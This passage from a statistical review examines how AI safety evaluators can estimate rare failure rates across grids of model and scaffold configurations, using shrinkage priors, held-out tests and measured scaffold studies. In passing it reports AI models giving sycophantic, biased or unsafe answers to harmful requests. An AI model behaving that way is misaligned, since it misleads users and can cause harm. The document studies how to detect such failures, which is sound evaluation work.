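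The horseshoe prior takes this further. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, use it for estimates of local areas, where each area has a direct survey result and a prediction from other data. The departure of area i from its prediction has a normal distribution with standard deviation τλᵢ. The global scale τ is the same for all areas and pulls them towards their predictions. The local scale λᵢ belongs to one area and can be very large, which lets that area escape the pull. If Dᵢ is the noise variance of the area's direct result, the fraction by which the model shrinks it is

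κᵢ = Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + τ²λᵢ²)

When τ and Dᵢ are both 1, the prior distribution of κᵢ is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1, which gives the horseshoe its name. The prior therefore favors pooling each area either almost fully or hardly at all. This is a continuous version of the mixture's division between ordinary cells and outliers.

For a very extreme result, the horseshoe's correction is about 2Dᵢ divided by the distance from the prediction. A result ten standard errors away would move by only about 0.2 standard errors, compared with about nine under a normal population with the running example's ratio of noise to spread. But a clean cell is not extreme, because its raw rate of zero is very close to the population mean of 0.2%, where the horseshoe shrinks most strongly.

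The best prior also depends on the purpose of the analysis. In Scottish lip cancer data, Bhadra and Polson found that smoothing each district towards its neighbours gave the best predictions for held-out districts. The horseshoe was better at flagging districts with exceptionally high or low rates, which the smoothing suppressed. An evaluator might reasonably use one model to predict untested cells and another to choose which tested cells to investigate.

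### Exchangeable and non-exchangeable cells

Cancer researchers face a small version of the same problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer that share a mutation. Each type is a basket, often with only a handful of patients. A plain hierarchical model treats all baskets as exchangeable draws from one population. The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, gives each basket some probability of belonging to that population and the remaining probability of being separate from it, with its own broad prior.

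*How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) notes that researchers often have little or no information about this probability before a trial. In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) set it to the usual 50% for every basket. The data then update it, but only weakly when a basket has few patients.

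For a rough equivalent in the grid, suppose each cell's failure rate has a 50% chance of being drawn from Beta(1, 499) and a 50% chance of being drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. Two failures in 50 runs now give an estimate of 4.3%, close to the bad cell's true rate. The roughly 24 ordinary cells with two failures also get 4.3%, and the roughly 265 with one failure get 1.0% instead of 0.36%. Even with this much weight on high failure rates, a cell with no failures gets an estimate of only 0.22%.

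Daniells and colleagues simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients each. The response rate was 15% in baskets where the drug was ineffective and 45% where it worked. They set each method's threshold so that, when the drug worked in no basket, each basket had a 10% chance of a false positive, which means declaring the drug effective where it isn't. The equivalent error in a safety grid is approving a dangerous configuration because its neighbours are safe.

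When the drug worked in one basket, the false-positive rate in the others rose to 16.9% with the plain hierarchical model and 11.8% with EXNEX. When it worked in two to four baskets, the plain model's rate was between 21.6% and 42.1%. EXNEX's rate reached 16.1% when the drug worked in four baskets but not the fifth. This case is closest to a single bad configuration among good ones. EXNEX was much safer here than full pooling, but its rate still exceeded the intended 10%.

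The team also tested a modified version that sets each basket's probability of exchangeability based on how closely its results match those of the other baskets. With 13 patients per basket, the more cautious form of this version kept the false-positive rate at or below 11.2%, but it gained less from pooling. When the drug worked in all five baskets, separate analysis detected the effect 88.0% of the time, the cautious version 89.8% and standard EXNEX 92.2%.

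### Shrinkage in simulated clinical trials

The most favourable recent evidence for shrinkage comes from *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated trials of 1,000 patients, with ten patient characteristics that defined 25 overlapping subgroups. About 247 patients in each trial had the event that the drug was meant to delay. They measured the drug's effect as a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the event occurs with and without the drug. A ratio of 1 means no benefit.

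In one scenario, the drug worked well overall but had a hazard ratio of exactly 1 in a subgroup with 30% of the patients. The ratio was 0.53 in the two other subgroups defined by the same characteristic and about 0.68 elsewhere. The team simulated this trial 1,000 times and compared three approaches:

- The standard analysis estimates each subgroup separately.
- One-way shrinkage fits a separate multilevel model for each characteristic, such as age group or region.
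- Global shrinkage puts all 25 subgroups in one model, here with a version of the horseshoe prior.

The table shows the results for the subgroup in which the drug didn't work. Error and bias are on the logarithmic scale, and a negative bias makes the drug look better than it is.

| Method | Typical error | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals | How often it ranked this subgroup worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
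| No shrinkage | 0.20 | 0.00 | 95% | 51% |
| One-way, weakest shrinkage | 0.22 | −0.09 | 93% | 63% |
| One-way, strongest shrinkage | 0.28 | −0.22 | 82% | 67% |
| Global horseshoe, weakest shrinkage | 0.28 | −0.19 | 81% | 65% |
| Global horseshoe, strongest shrinkage | 0.31 | −0.24 | 73% | 65% |
| Complete pooling | 0.41 | −0.39 | 15% | cannot rank |

Shrinkage made the estimate for the exceptional subgroup worse, as the theory predicts. A bias of −0.24 means that a useless drug typically seems to reduce the hazard by about 21%. But every shrinkage method was better than the standard analysis at identifying the worst subgroup, probably because the subgroups ranged in size from 15% to 80% of the patients. Small subgroups often have extreme raw results by chance. Shrinkage moves those results the most toward the overall average, so a larger subgroup with a real problem is more likely to stand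 out.

Shrinkage also gave better estimates for whichever subgroup looked worst. Without it, the 95% intervals for that subgroup contained the true value only 81% of the time, because researchers had picked the subgroup for its extreme result. With shrinkage, they contained it 89% to 93% of the time. An analyst may therefore prefer the standard estimate for a subgroup chosen in advance, but does better with shrinkage when asking about the worst-looking one.

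A second set of simulations used a continuous outcome, 500 patients and 15 subgroups. The standard analysis found the worst subgroup 70% of the time, one-way shrinkage 77% to 79% and global shrinkage 89% or 90%. Most of the global model's advantage came from adjusting for the other patient characteristics, since the one-way models reached 87% to 89% with the same adjustment.

In a real trial of a lymphoma drug, patients in the lowest-risk group had a raw hazard ratio of 1.17, which suggests harm, but the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. The shrinkage estimates for this group ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, all suggesting benefit. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrinkage estimates beside the standard ones in charts of subgroup results.

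### Why rare failures are harder

In the first simulation, the subgroup without a benefit had about 300 patients, and dozens of them had the event, which was enough to give the subgroup a measurable result of its own. Its true effect was about two standard errors from the overall effect. The bad cell in the AI grid has an expected 2.5 failures, and sometimes it has none and looks the same as thousands of other cells.

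The grid also has far more cells that could look bad by chance. If every cell has 50 runs, the 5% cell has the most failures, with no ties, in only about 24% of tests. Shrinkage with a single beta population can't raise that figure, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. With unequal numbers of runs, shrinkage could improve the figure somewhat, but it would probably make a bad cell with very few runs harder to identify.

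Wolbers and colleagues did not simulate pass/fail outcomes or counts, but they expect their main conclusions to extend to both and cite an unpublished thesis with similar results. Even if the conclusions hold for common outcomes, such as a response in 30% of patients, they may fail when most groups have no events.

### Checking for a hidden outlier

An evaluator can test whether a cell fits the population by fitting the model to the other cells and predicting the omitted cell's result. The cell has to be left out because it would otherwise pull the model towards itself and look less unusual. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, developed a test of this kind and applied it to surgical deaths. It measures the conflict between a unit's own data and the prediction from the other units' data.

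Predictions from the other cells in the grid give a cell a 0.8% chance of two or more failures in 50 runs. Two failures are therefore mildly surprising, but about 26 ordinary cells would have at least that many. The chance of three or more is 0.07%, and only about two ordinary cells would have them. The predicted chance of no failures is 91%, so this check can't detect a bad cell that passes all its runs.

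Leaving out one cell at a time can also miss a problem that many cells share. If one fine-tune is bad, the model will correctly predict the missing cell's result from the other 639 cells with that fine-tune. The evaluator should therefore leave out the whole fine-tune and predict its results from the other four. Refitting the model for each group can be slow, but *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) describes a faster approximation for finding groups that conflict with the rest. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) proposes diagnostics that need only the output of the original fit. They can flag an outlier even if it has little effect on the fitted model, which is usually the case for a single bad cell among 3,200.

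Another check is to simulate new grids from the fitted population and compare them with the real one. *Comment* (2007), a response to a paper on checking hierarchical models, supports both this check and leaving groups out. Under Beta(1, 499), about 2.3 cells in a simulated grid would have three or more failures. Under the mixture with 2% outliers, about 41 would, so a real grid with 41 such cells would rule out the single beta distribution. One bad cell would add only 0.5 to the expected count, far too little to notice.

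Evaluators can also fit several population shapes and compare them, but the shape with the best standard score for predictive accuracy may not be the one that handles outliers best. In the baseball data, Pericchi and Perez found that two common scores were slightly better for the normal population, although the differences were small compared with their uncertainty. Yet the 80% prediction intervals from the Cauchy models included Clemente's final average, while those from the normal models did not. The two scores add up accuracy over all players, so one exceptional player has little effect on them. Reporting how much each cell's estimate changes between plausible shapes is safer than choosing one shape by its score.

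Finally, evaluators should report the raw counts next to the pooled rates. The table shows both for four cells, with pooled rates computed under the single beta distribution and under the mixture with 2% outliers.

| Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound from the cell's own runs | Pooled estimate, Beta(1, 499) | Pooled estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 0.18% | 0.19% |
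| 50 | 2 | 12.1% | 0.55% | 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.018% | 0.018% |

In the Beta(1, 499) column alone, the untested cell and the cell with 50 clean runs look equally safe. The counts show that the first has no test results and that the second could still fail 5% of the time.

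## Tests on AI evaluation data with most of the results held back

Researchers can test pooled estimates on existing AI evaluation data. They take a dataset with many results for every cell, hide most of the results, estimate each cell's failure rate from the rest, and compare the estimates with the rates in the full data. This test is more realistic than a simulation, whose designers choose the failure rates. Researchers usually repeat it with many random selections, since a single one might favour a method by luck.

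Suppose a developer has run each of 320 cells 2,000 times. A researcher could fit a multilevel model to 20 runs from each cell and compare its 320 estimates with the failure rates over all 2,000 runs. The researcher could also check coverage, since about 95% of the model's 95% intervals should contain the rate over all 2,000 runs.

The full-data rate usually includes the runs that the method used, which favours the raw rate. If the method uses every run, the raw rate has zero error by definition. Most studies also remove some results from every cell instead of removing whole cells, so they provide more evidence about sparsely tested configurations than about untested ones.

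### HiBayES

The best-known multilevel software for AI evaluation comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its simplest model estimates one AI model's accuracy in several domains:

correct answers in a domain ~ Binomial(n, p)

log-odds of p ~ Normal(μ, σ)

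σ ~ half-normal with scale 0.1

Here μ is the typical log-odds across domains, and σ is the spread between them. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.1, it gives a 95% probability that σ is below 0.2.

The first example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimates the model's accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw scores. These estimates are 1.8 apart on the log-odds scale, so each is about 0.9 from their midpoint, much farther than is typical under the prior. The prior still had little effect because there were thousands of answers. A second example adds GPT-4o and splits each domain into two benchmarks, the smallest with 257 questions.

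The third example is sparser. It covers 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a plain binomial model.

None of the three examples holds back any data, so they show how to use the software but don't test whether its estimates for small groups are accurate. A web page about the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* repeats the claim that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed because one model estimates all the parameters together. The simulations by Ogle and colleagues showed that estimating them together is not always enough.

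The paper's rule for comparing two AI models is riskier when data are sparse. Under this rule, the models' performance counts as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if the wider interval contains all of the narrower one. In the grid, less testing would make a cell more likely to count as equivalent to another, because its interval would be wider. For example, a cell with 20 clean runs and a flat prior has an interval from zero to 13.3%, which contains the narrow interval of a thoroughly tested cell that fails 0.2% of the time. The two cells would count as equivalent even though the first could fail one time in ten.

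### What the tight prior does to a bad cell

Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, which is true for a benchmark with thousands of answers but not for a safety grid with a typical failure rate of 0.2%. If an evaluator used their half-normal prior with scale 0.1 on such a grid, the model would put 95% of cells between about 0.16% and 0.25% before any results were added.

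Suppose one cell fails 2% of the time, ten times the typical rate. Its log-odds of failure are 2.3 above the others, or 23 times the prior's scale. The table shows the estimate for this cell if its results match its true rate exactly, the evaluator knows the typical rate, and the other cells have too few failures to reveal much about the spread.

| Runs | Failures | Raw rate | Estimate with the half-normal prior | Estimate with Beta(1, 499) |
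|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.20% | 0.36% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.27% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

After 50 runs, the failure barely changes the estimate. Even ten failures in 500 runs, where a typical cell would have about one, raise it only from 0.20% to 0.27%.

Let d be the cell's distance above the typical log-odds. After averaging over σ, the prior probability of a large d falls roughly in proportion to e^(−d/0.1), or e^(−10d). Each failure multiplies the likelihood by about e^d, so after y failures the prior times the likelihood is roughly proportional to e^((y − 10)d). The prior therefore offsets about ten failures, whereas a scale of 0.5 instead of 0.1 would offset about two.

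If the other cells had been tested thoroughly and were nearly identical, the estimated spread would be even smaller, and the bad cell would need still more failures to stand out.

The GAIA model treats a sparse cell very differently, giving each combination of task, model and reasoning setting its own rate from a beta distribution. That distribution's prior sample size has an exponential prior with a mean of 10. If the size stayed at 10, a cell with one failure in 50 runs would have an estimated failure rate of 1.7%, more than eight times the 0.20% in the table. An evaluator would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same cell depending on which of the paper's two examples they followed.

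Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which simulate data from the model before fitting it. Safety grids simulated with the half-normal prior practically never contain a cell at ten times the typical failure rate, and a prior predictive check would reveal this problem if the evaluator looked for such cells.

### Stability with less data

A follow-up at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, compares hierarchical models with other methods on less data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tests four ways of measuring uncertainty:

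- Naive confidence intervals treat all results as independent.
- The item-level bootstrap draws new samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate varies between samples.
- The cluster bootstrap does the same but draws whole groups of related results.
- A hierarchical Bayesian model pools the groups.

On question-and-answer benchmarks, the methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look significantly different when they are not. When the researchers varied the amount of data on an agentic benchmark, estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which accounts for the groups, shifted substantially. The hierarchical model's estimates of how reasoning effort affects performance were four times less sensitive to the change.

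This supports pooling for estimating an effect that many tasks share. It is weaker evidence about individual cells, because a stable estimate can be wrong. Complete pooling would also be stable, since removing half the runs from every cell barely changes the grid's average. With the half-normal prior, the estimate for the 2% cell would be about 0.2% whether the cell had 50 runs or 25.

Naive intervals are also easy to beat. They usually rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that these intervals are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks, and recommends them only for benchmarks with thousands of examples. Simple alternatives that need no pooling, such as the exact bounds used earlier for clean cells, are a fairer comparison.

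### Treating prompts as cells

The prompt tests by Tironi and colleagues are closer to the problem of deployment configurations. They use data from PromptEval (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a method for estimating how much an AI model's score depends on the wording of its prompt. Each table in the data shows whether a model answered each question correctly under each of many prompt templates. There are 855 tables for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each covering 100 templates.

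PromptEval fits one effect for each template and one for each question. Its developers reported that it could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 MMLU templates from 2% of the answers, the number needed to fully test two templates. One version, pIRT, uses only the answers, while another, X-pIRT, also uses features such as prompt embeddings.

Tironi and colleagues use a simpler model that ignores which questions each template received. They count each template's correct answers and fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions to all the templates. They choose the number of distributions using BIC, a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

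To score each method, the team sorted the estimated and true template scores separately from lowest to highest, then averaged the gaps between the two lists. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for 300 and 1,500 visible answers. BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and LMentry contains elementary language tasks.

| Visible answers | Benchmark | Beta mixture | pIRT | X-pIRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
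| 300 | MMLU | 3.68 | 8.53 | 5.90 |
| 300 | BBH | 5.25 | 8.67 | 3.70 |
| 300 | LMentry | 6.58 | 8.91 | 5.51 |
| 1,500 | MMLU | 1.49 | 3.11 | 1.05 |
| 1,500 | BBH | 2.60 | 4.76 | 2.06 |
| 1,500 | LMentry | 3.20 | 4.84 | 5.08 |

With 300 answers on MMLU, each template has about three, so its raw score is almost always 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. An average gap of 3.68 points is small for so little data. X-pIRT was the most accurate method on BBH and on MMLU with 900 or more answers, which suggests that prompt and question features help in some datasets.

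This test does not check whether a method identifies the right template as bad. Sorting removes the templates' identities, so a method that swapped the scores of the best and worst templates would get the same result. The measure is also insensitive to a single outlier. If one MMLU template scored 40 points below its estimate and the other 99 estimates were exact, the average gap would be only 0.4 points.

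Tironi and colleagues also report errors at particular points of the distribution, including the 5th percentile, where the worst templates are. This low end matters most to a safety evaluator. The beta mixture was more accurate than pIRT at almost every point. The exception was the 5th percentile on LMentry, where pIRT was better with every amount of data.

### Too few runs to see a second group

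The same study tested the methods on repeated attempts at maths and science tasks. Each task had 80 recorded attempts, and the methods were given as few as five. One target was the probability that 60 attempts in a row succeed, averaged over the tasks. An operator who will run a configuration many times might want a similar figure.

Raising each task's raw success rate to the 60th power gives a poor estimate of its chance of 60 straight successes. A task with five successes in five attempts gets an estimate of 100%, but if it really fails once in 20 attempts, the chance is only 5%. With five attempts per task on the maths benchmarks in one collection, this method had an average error of 17 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the beta mixture. On 3,600 science questions, the errors were 14.5 and 1.8 points.

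The mixture typically needed 15 attempts per task, and the raw method 35, to bring the average error on this and a related target within three points. Pooling was most useful for predicting beyond the observed number of attempts. Once each task had at least as many attempts as the target required, a direct formula without pooling was more accurate.

Having few attempts per cell also limits how well the fitted mixtures can detect unusual cells. BIC chose a single beta distribution in 95% of the fits. It did so in every fit to the 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, but it chose at least two distributions in 75% of the fits with 35 or more attempts per question. The second group was probably present in both cases, but five attempts per question were too few to detect it.

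A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, and m attempts per task can determine at most m of them, however many tasks there are. Determining a mixture of two distributions therefore takes at least five attempts per task. An evaluator who runs each of 3,200 cells four times cannot learn from those runs alone whether the grid consists of one group or a majority and a small group of outliers.

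### Predicting which clean prompts will fail

The test most relevant to rare failures is whether a method can predict which prompts that passed a short test will fail a longer one. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, five times each on two small models. They then ran every prompt another 150 times and withheld those results from the prediction method.

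| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with 5 clean runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The short test measured the average failure rate almost perfectly but missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and most of those that could make Gemma fail. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, an earlier study by one of the two researchers, similarly found that models that looked alike with up to three runs per prompt had failure rates that varied substantially across prompts and temperature settings.

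All prompts with five clean runs have the same raw rate, so a beta-binomial model would give them the same estimate. To tell them apart, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a surrogate model on the short-test results, using an embedding of each prompt and 35 measures of the prompt's text, such as length and reading difficulty. The surrogate predicted each prompt's risk without using results from that prompt or any other with the same intent, so this part of the test resembles predicting an untested cell.

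Among the tenth of Qwen's clean prompts with the highest predicted risk, 201 of 493 failed in the longer test. This 40.8% failure rate was 2.54 times the average for clean prompts. For Gemma, 40 of 561 failed, a rate 1.87 times the average. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well, at 2.40 and 1.68 times the average. These results are better evidence for using embeddings than the weak correlations with question difficulty described earlier, but they cover only two models and one main benchmark.

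An evaluator who could retest only a tenth of the clean prompts would therefore find about 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's by using the scores to choose them, compared with 10% by choosing at random. Broadwater and Broadwater conclude that the scores can guide further testing but cannot certify that a prompt is safe.

Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with a human grader 80% of the time. The human accepted about a fifth of the responses it marked as failures. Running each prompt many times makes this problem worse. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a prompt that produced only safe responses would have a 14% chance of at least one apparent failure in 150 runs.

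Broadwater and Broadwater also warn that their results don't show that the predictions transfer to new domains, real users' requests or changed system configurations. The study's units are user prompts under one fixed configuration, whereas a deployment grid varies the configuration.

A smaller test in the same paper shows why the warning matters. The researchers ran 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark through Qwen, with and without a short system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. Without the prompt, 36 requests caused a failure in the first five runs and another 21 did so in the next 20, compared with four and two with the prompt. Changing one part of the configuration greatly changed a request's risk, but the set is too small to show how well a ranking from one version would work in the other.

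### Earlier tests on small groups

These studies build on earlier work that used pooling to measure accuracy for small groups of people or questions. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested a system that uses patient records to choose who gets extra care after leaving hospital. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full data and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Four categories of race, four of age and two of gender gave 32 groups. In a typical sample, eight groups had fewer than ten admissions.

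Their method predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender categories and several medical measures. It also gives each group a term of its own, so that an unusual group can depart from the prediction. To avoid fitting noise, it uses the lasso, which penalises the total size of all the terms. If the other terms stay fixed, the penalty moves a group's own term towards zero by

λσ²/(2n)

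where n is the group's number of records, σ² is the variance of a single record, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the term is smaller than this amount, it becomes exactly zero. A group with ten records thus needs a departure ten times as large as a group with 100 before the method gives it any estimate of its own. For groups above the threshold, the movement stays the same however extreme the result, much as in limited translation.

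Across 20 draws and six measures of performance, the new method's estimates were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups with 25 records or fewer. James-Stein and empirical Bayes estimates were about as accurate as the new method's. The new method was usually the best of the three for small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for large ones. The new method's intervals were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates and had close to the intended coverage. Another Bayesian regression method produced even narrower intervals, but their coverage was well below the intended level.

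Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether the groups differed and found no significant difference in the false negative rate, the share of patients needing extra care whom the system did not select. They attributed this to small samples and explicitly did not conclude that the groups had equal rates. The same caution applies when a multilevel model estimates the spread between configurations as close to zero.

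Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, did a similar test with topics in question-and-answer benchmarks. They first predict the accuracy for each topic with a regression, then combine the prediction with the topic's raw score:

estimate = [σ²/(σ² + A)] × prediction + [A/(σ² + A)] × raw score

σ² is the noise variance of the raw score, and A measures how far true scores typically are from the predictions. Suppose the regression predicts 70% accuracy for a topic, but the AI model's true accuracy is 40% and it gets four of ten questions right. The noise variance is 0.4 × 0.6/10 = 0.024. If A is 0.01, the topic's own score has a weight of 29% and the estimate is 61%, so ten results are too few to correct the wrong prediction, even when the outcome is common.

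The team tested four small language models on benchmarks with between 40 and more than 200 groups each, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. In the multiple-choice tests, empirical Bayes had an average squared error 30% lower than the raw scores and 20% lower than the regression. Its intervals were 20% narrower than those from the raw scores. Coverage was above 90% in most cases, but the target was 95%.

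Pooling did not always reduce error. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most groups were large, the raw scores had an average squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 for empirical Bayes and 0.0195 for the regression. Empirical Bayes avoided most of the error in the regression's predictions, but was still less accurate than the raw scores alone.

Most of the regression's useful information came from the language model's identity and its confidence in its answers. Removing the embeddings or task features made little difference. In effect, the regression predicted similar accuracy for all of a model's topics, so it would be of little help in finding a topic where that model is unusually bad.

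### From common errors to rare failures

Most of these tests use outcomes that are far more common than safety failures. If an AI model gets 70% of questions right, ten questions produce three errors on average, and differences between groups soon become visible. A cell that fails 0.2% of the time has a 98% chance of showing no failures in ten runs. Success in predicting common errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for rare failures.

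Researchers can't fix this by applying the same design to existing datasets, because the full data would be too sparse to serve as the true failure rates. A cell that fails 0.2% of the time has an 85% chance of passing all 80 attempts that Tironi and colleagues used as their reference, and a 74% chance of passing all 150 runs in Broadwater and Broadwater's long test. Measuring that rate with a relative error of 50% takes about 2,000 runs per cell, or 640,000 for a test of 320 cells.

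The scores are also mostly averages over cells. Milletarì and Kundu point out that each step of averaging, from attempts to tasks and from tasks to scenarios, loses information about the level below. They cite Thinkingbox, a recent benchmark for agents, where no model was best in every scenario even though some led the overall ranking. Averaging the errors of a statistical method loses information in the same way. In the earlier grid with one 5% cell, a study that reported only the total error would make pooling look like a clear success, even though pooling made the estimate for that cell worse.

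Few of these studies report the error for the worst cell. Fogliato and colleagues plot the error for each group in four datasets. Herlihy and colleagues report small groups separately, but a small group isn't necessarily a bad one. Tironi and colleagues report 5th-percentile results, which cover the low end of the distribution but don't identify the prompts in it.

Researchers could fill this gap with the data they already have, at least for common outcomes. They could split the hidden results in half and use the first half to identify the worst 5% of cells. They could then use the second half to measure how far the pooled estimates for those cells were from their true rates. Using the same results for both steps would exaggerate the error, because some cells look worst only by chance.

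## Measured grids: how much AI configurations really differ

Partial pooling works well when configurations behave alike. In 2026, several studies measured how alike they are by running the same tests across many combinations of model and scaffold. The results for most combinations were fairly predictable from those of their neighbours, but a few differed from the prediction by more than 20 percentage points.

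### Six models in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested each of six leading models of February 2026 on the same safety questions in four configurations. In the direct configuration, the model simply answers the question. In ReAct, it can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy can then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the results.

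The four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and sycophancy, which here means giving the answer that matches the user's stated views. Across 60,112 scored answers, the direct configuration answered safely 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1%, the multi-agent scaffold 75.0% and map-reduce 68.6%.

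Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This is a weak reason to pool the scaffolds, because a factor can explain little of the variance and still make a dangerous difference. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variance lies between individual answers, and a drop of seven points in one scaffold adds little to it. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If one cell in the 3,200-cell grid fails 5% of the time and the rest fail 0.2% of the time, the difference between cells explains less than 0.04% of the variance.

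Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the overall safety rate by 0.8 points compared with direct use, which the study counted as equivalent because the difference was less than two points. But it lowered the score on BBQ by 7.6 points and raised the score on TruthfulQA by 4.1.

### What main effects predict

Suppose Gringras had tested Claude Opus 4.6 in every configuration except map-reduce. A statistical model with only main effects assumes that map-reduce changes every AI model's results by the same amount. The simplest version predicts Opus's map-reduce rate on the sycophancy questions by taking its direct rate and adding the average change in the other four AI models with usable sycophancy data. The table shows this prediction for Opus and, separately, for Llama 4.

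| Non-sycophantic answers | Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, direct | 49.0% | 11.0% |
| Average change in the other four models | +4.8 points | −4.1 points |
| Predicted, map-reduce | 53.8% | 6.9% |
| Measured, map-reduce | 32.2% | 29.8% |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so both predictions are in the wrong direction. The same calculation in log-odds, the scale of the logistic model, gives 57% and 9%. Including the two measured cells in the fit doesn't help much, because their changes nearly cancel. The estimated effect of map-reduce is then close to zero, and the fitted rates are about 44% for Opus and 17% for Llama 4.

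Main effects predict most other cells much better. If we leave out each of the 15 scaffolded sycophancy cells in turn and predict it from the main effects, the median error is about three points, and 11 of the 15 predictions are within four points. Only the predictions for Opus and Llama 4 with map-reduce are off by more than ten points.

An interaction term can allow for such surprises, but only four other models are available for estimating how much reactions to map-reduce vary. If the reactions are normally distributed in log-odds, a 95% prediction interval for Opus runs from 12% to 93%, which contains the measured rate but is too wide to be of much use. The interval for Llama 4 runs from 3% to 28% and just misses the measured 29.8%.

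Sycophancy is a common failure. The study's closest example of a rare one is DeepSeek V3.2 giving biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions, where the passage doesn't contain the answer. It did so 2.7% of the time in the direct configuration and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce. An evaluator who tested only the direct configuration would have underestimated the map-reduce failure rate about tenfold.

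The spread between configurations also depends on the model. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst configuration was 27.7 points for DeepSeek and 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini's figure covers only three benchmarks. A statistical model with one common spread would probably pool DeepSeek's cells too much and Gemini's too little.

### A reliability of 0.251

Gringras also asked whether a single safety score, averaged over everything, could rank the models. The reliability coefficient G measures this:

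G = V_model / (V_model + V_error)

V_model is the variance of the models' long-run average scores over all scaffolds and benchmarks of the kind tested. V_error is the extra variance from testing only four scaffolds and four benchmarks. If G is near 1, the models would rank in much the same order on a new set of scaffolds and benchmarks. If G is near 0, the ranking depends mostly on which scaffolds and benchmarks were chosen.

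The estimate was 0.251. The models' long-run averages had an estimated standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the error from the choice of tests was about 4.5 points, so ranking two models by their average scores could easily put them in the wrong order.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, which spans useless to very good. It is so wide because the analysis had only five models, after Gringras excluded Gemini for its missing sycophancy results. Gringras calculated the interval by drawing five models at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating G each time. With so few models, dropping one or counting another twice can change the result completely. G also changes with the data, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falling to zero if the analysis includes records that Gringras later excluded.

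Gringras concludes that a single score should not decide whether to deploy a model, and that developers need to test each specific configuration. The coefficient supports the first conclusion but is weaker evidence for the second, because 58.8% of the random variance comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, whatever the scaffold. The stronger argument for testing each configuration is that map-reduce had opposite effects on Opus and Llama 4, which the other scaffolds' results would not have revealed.

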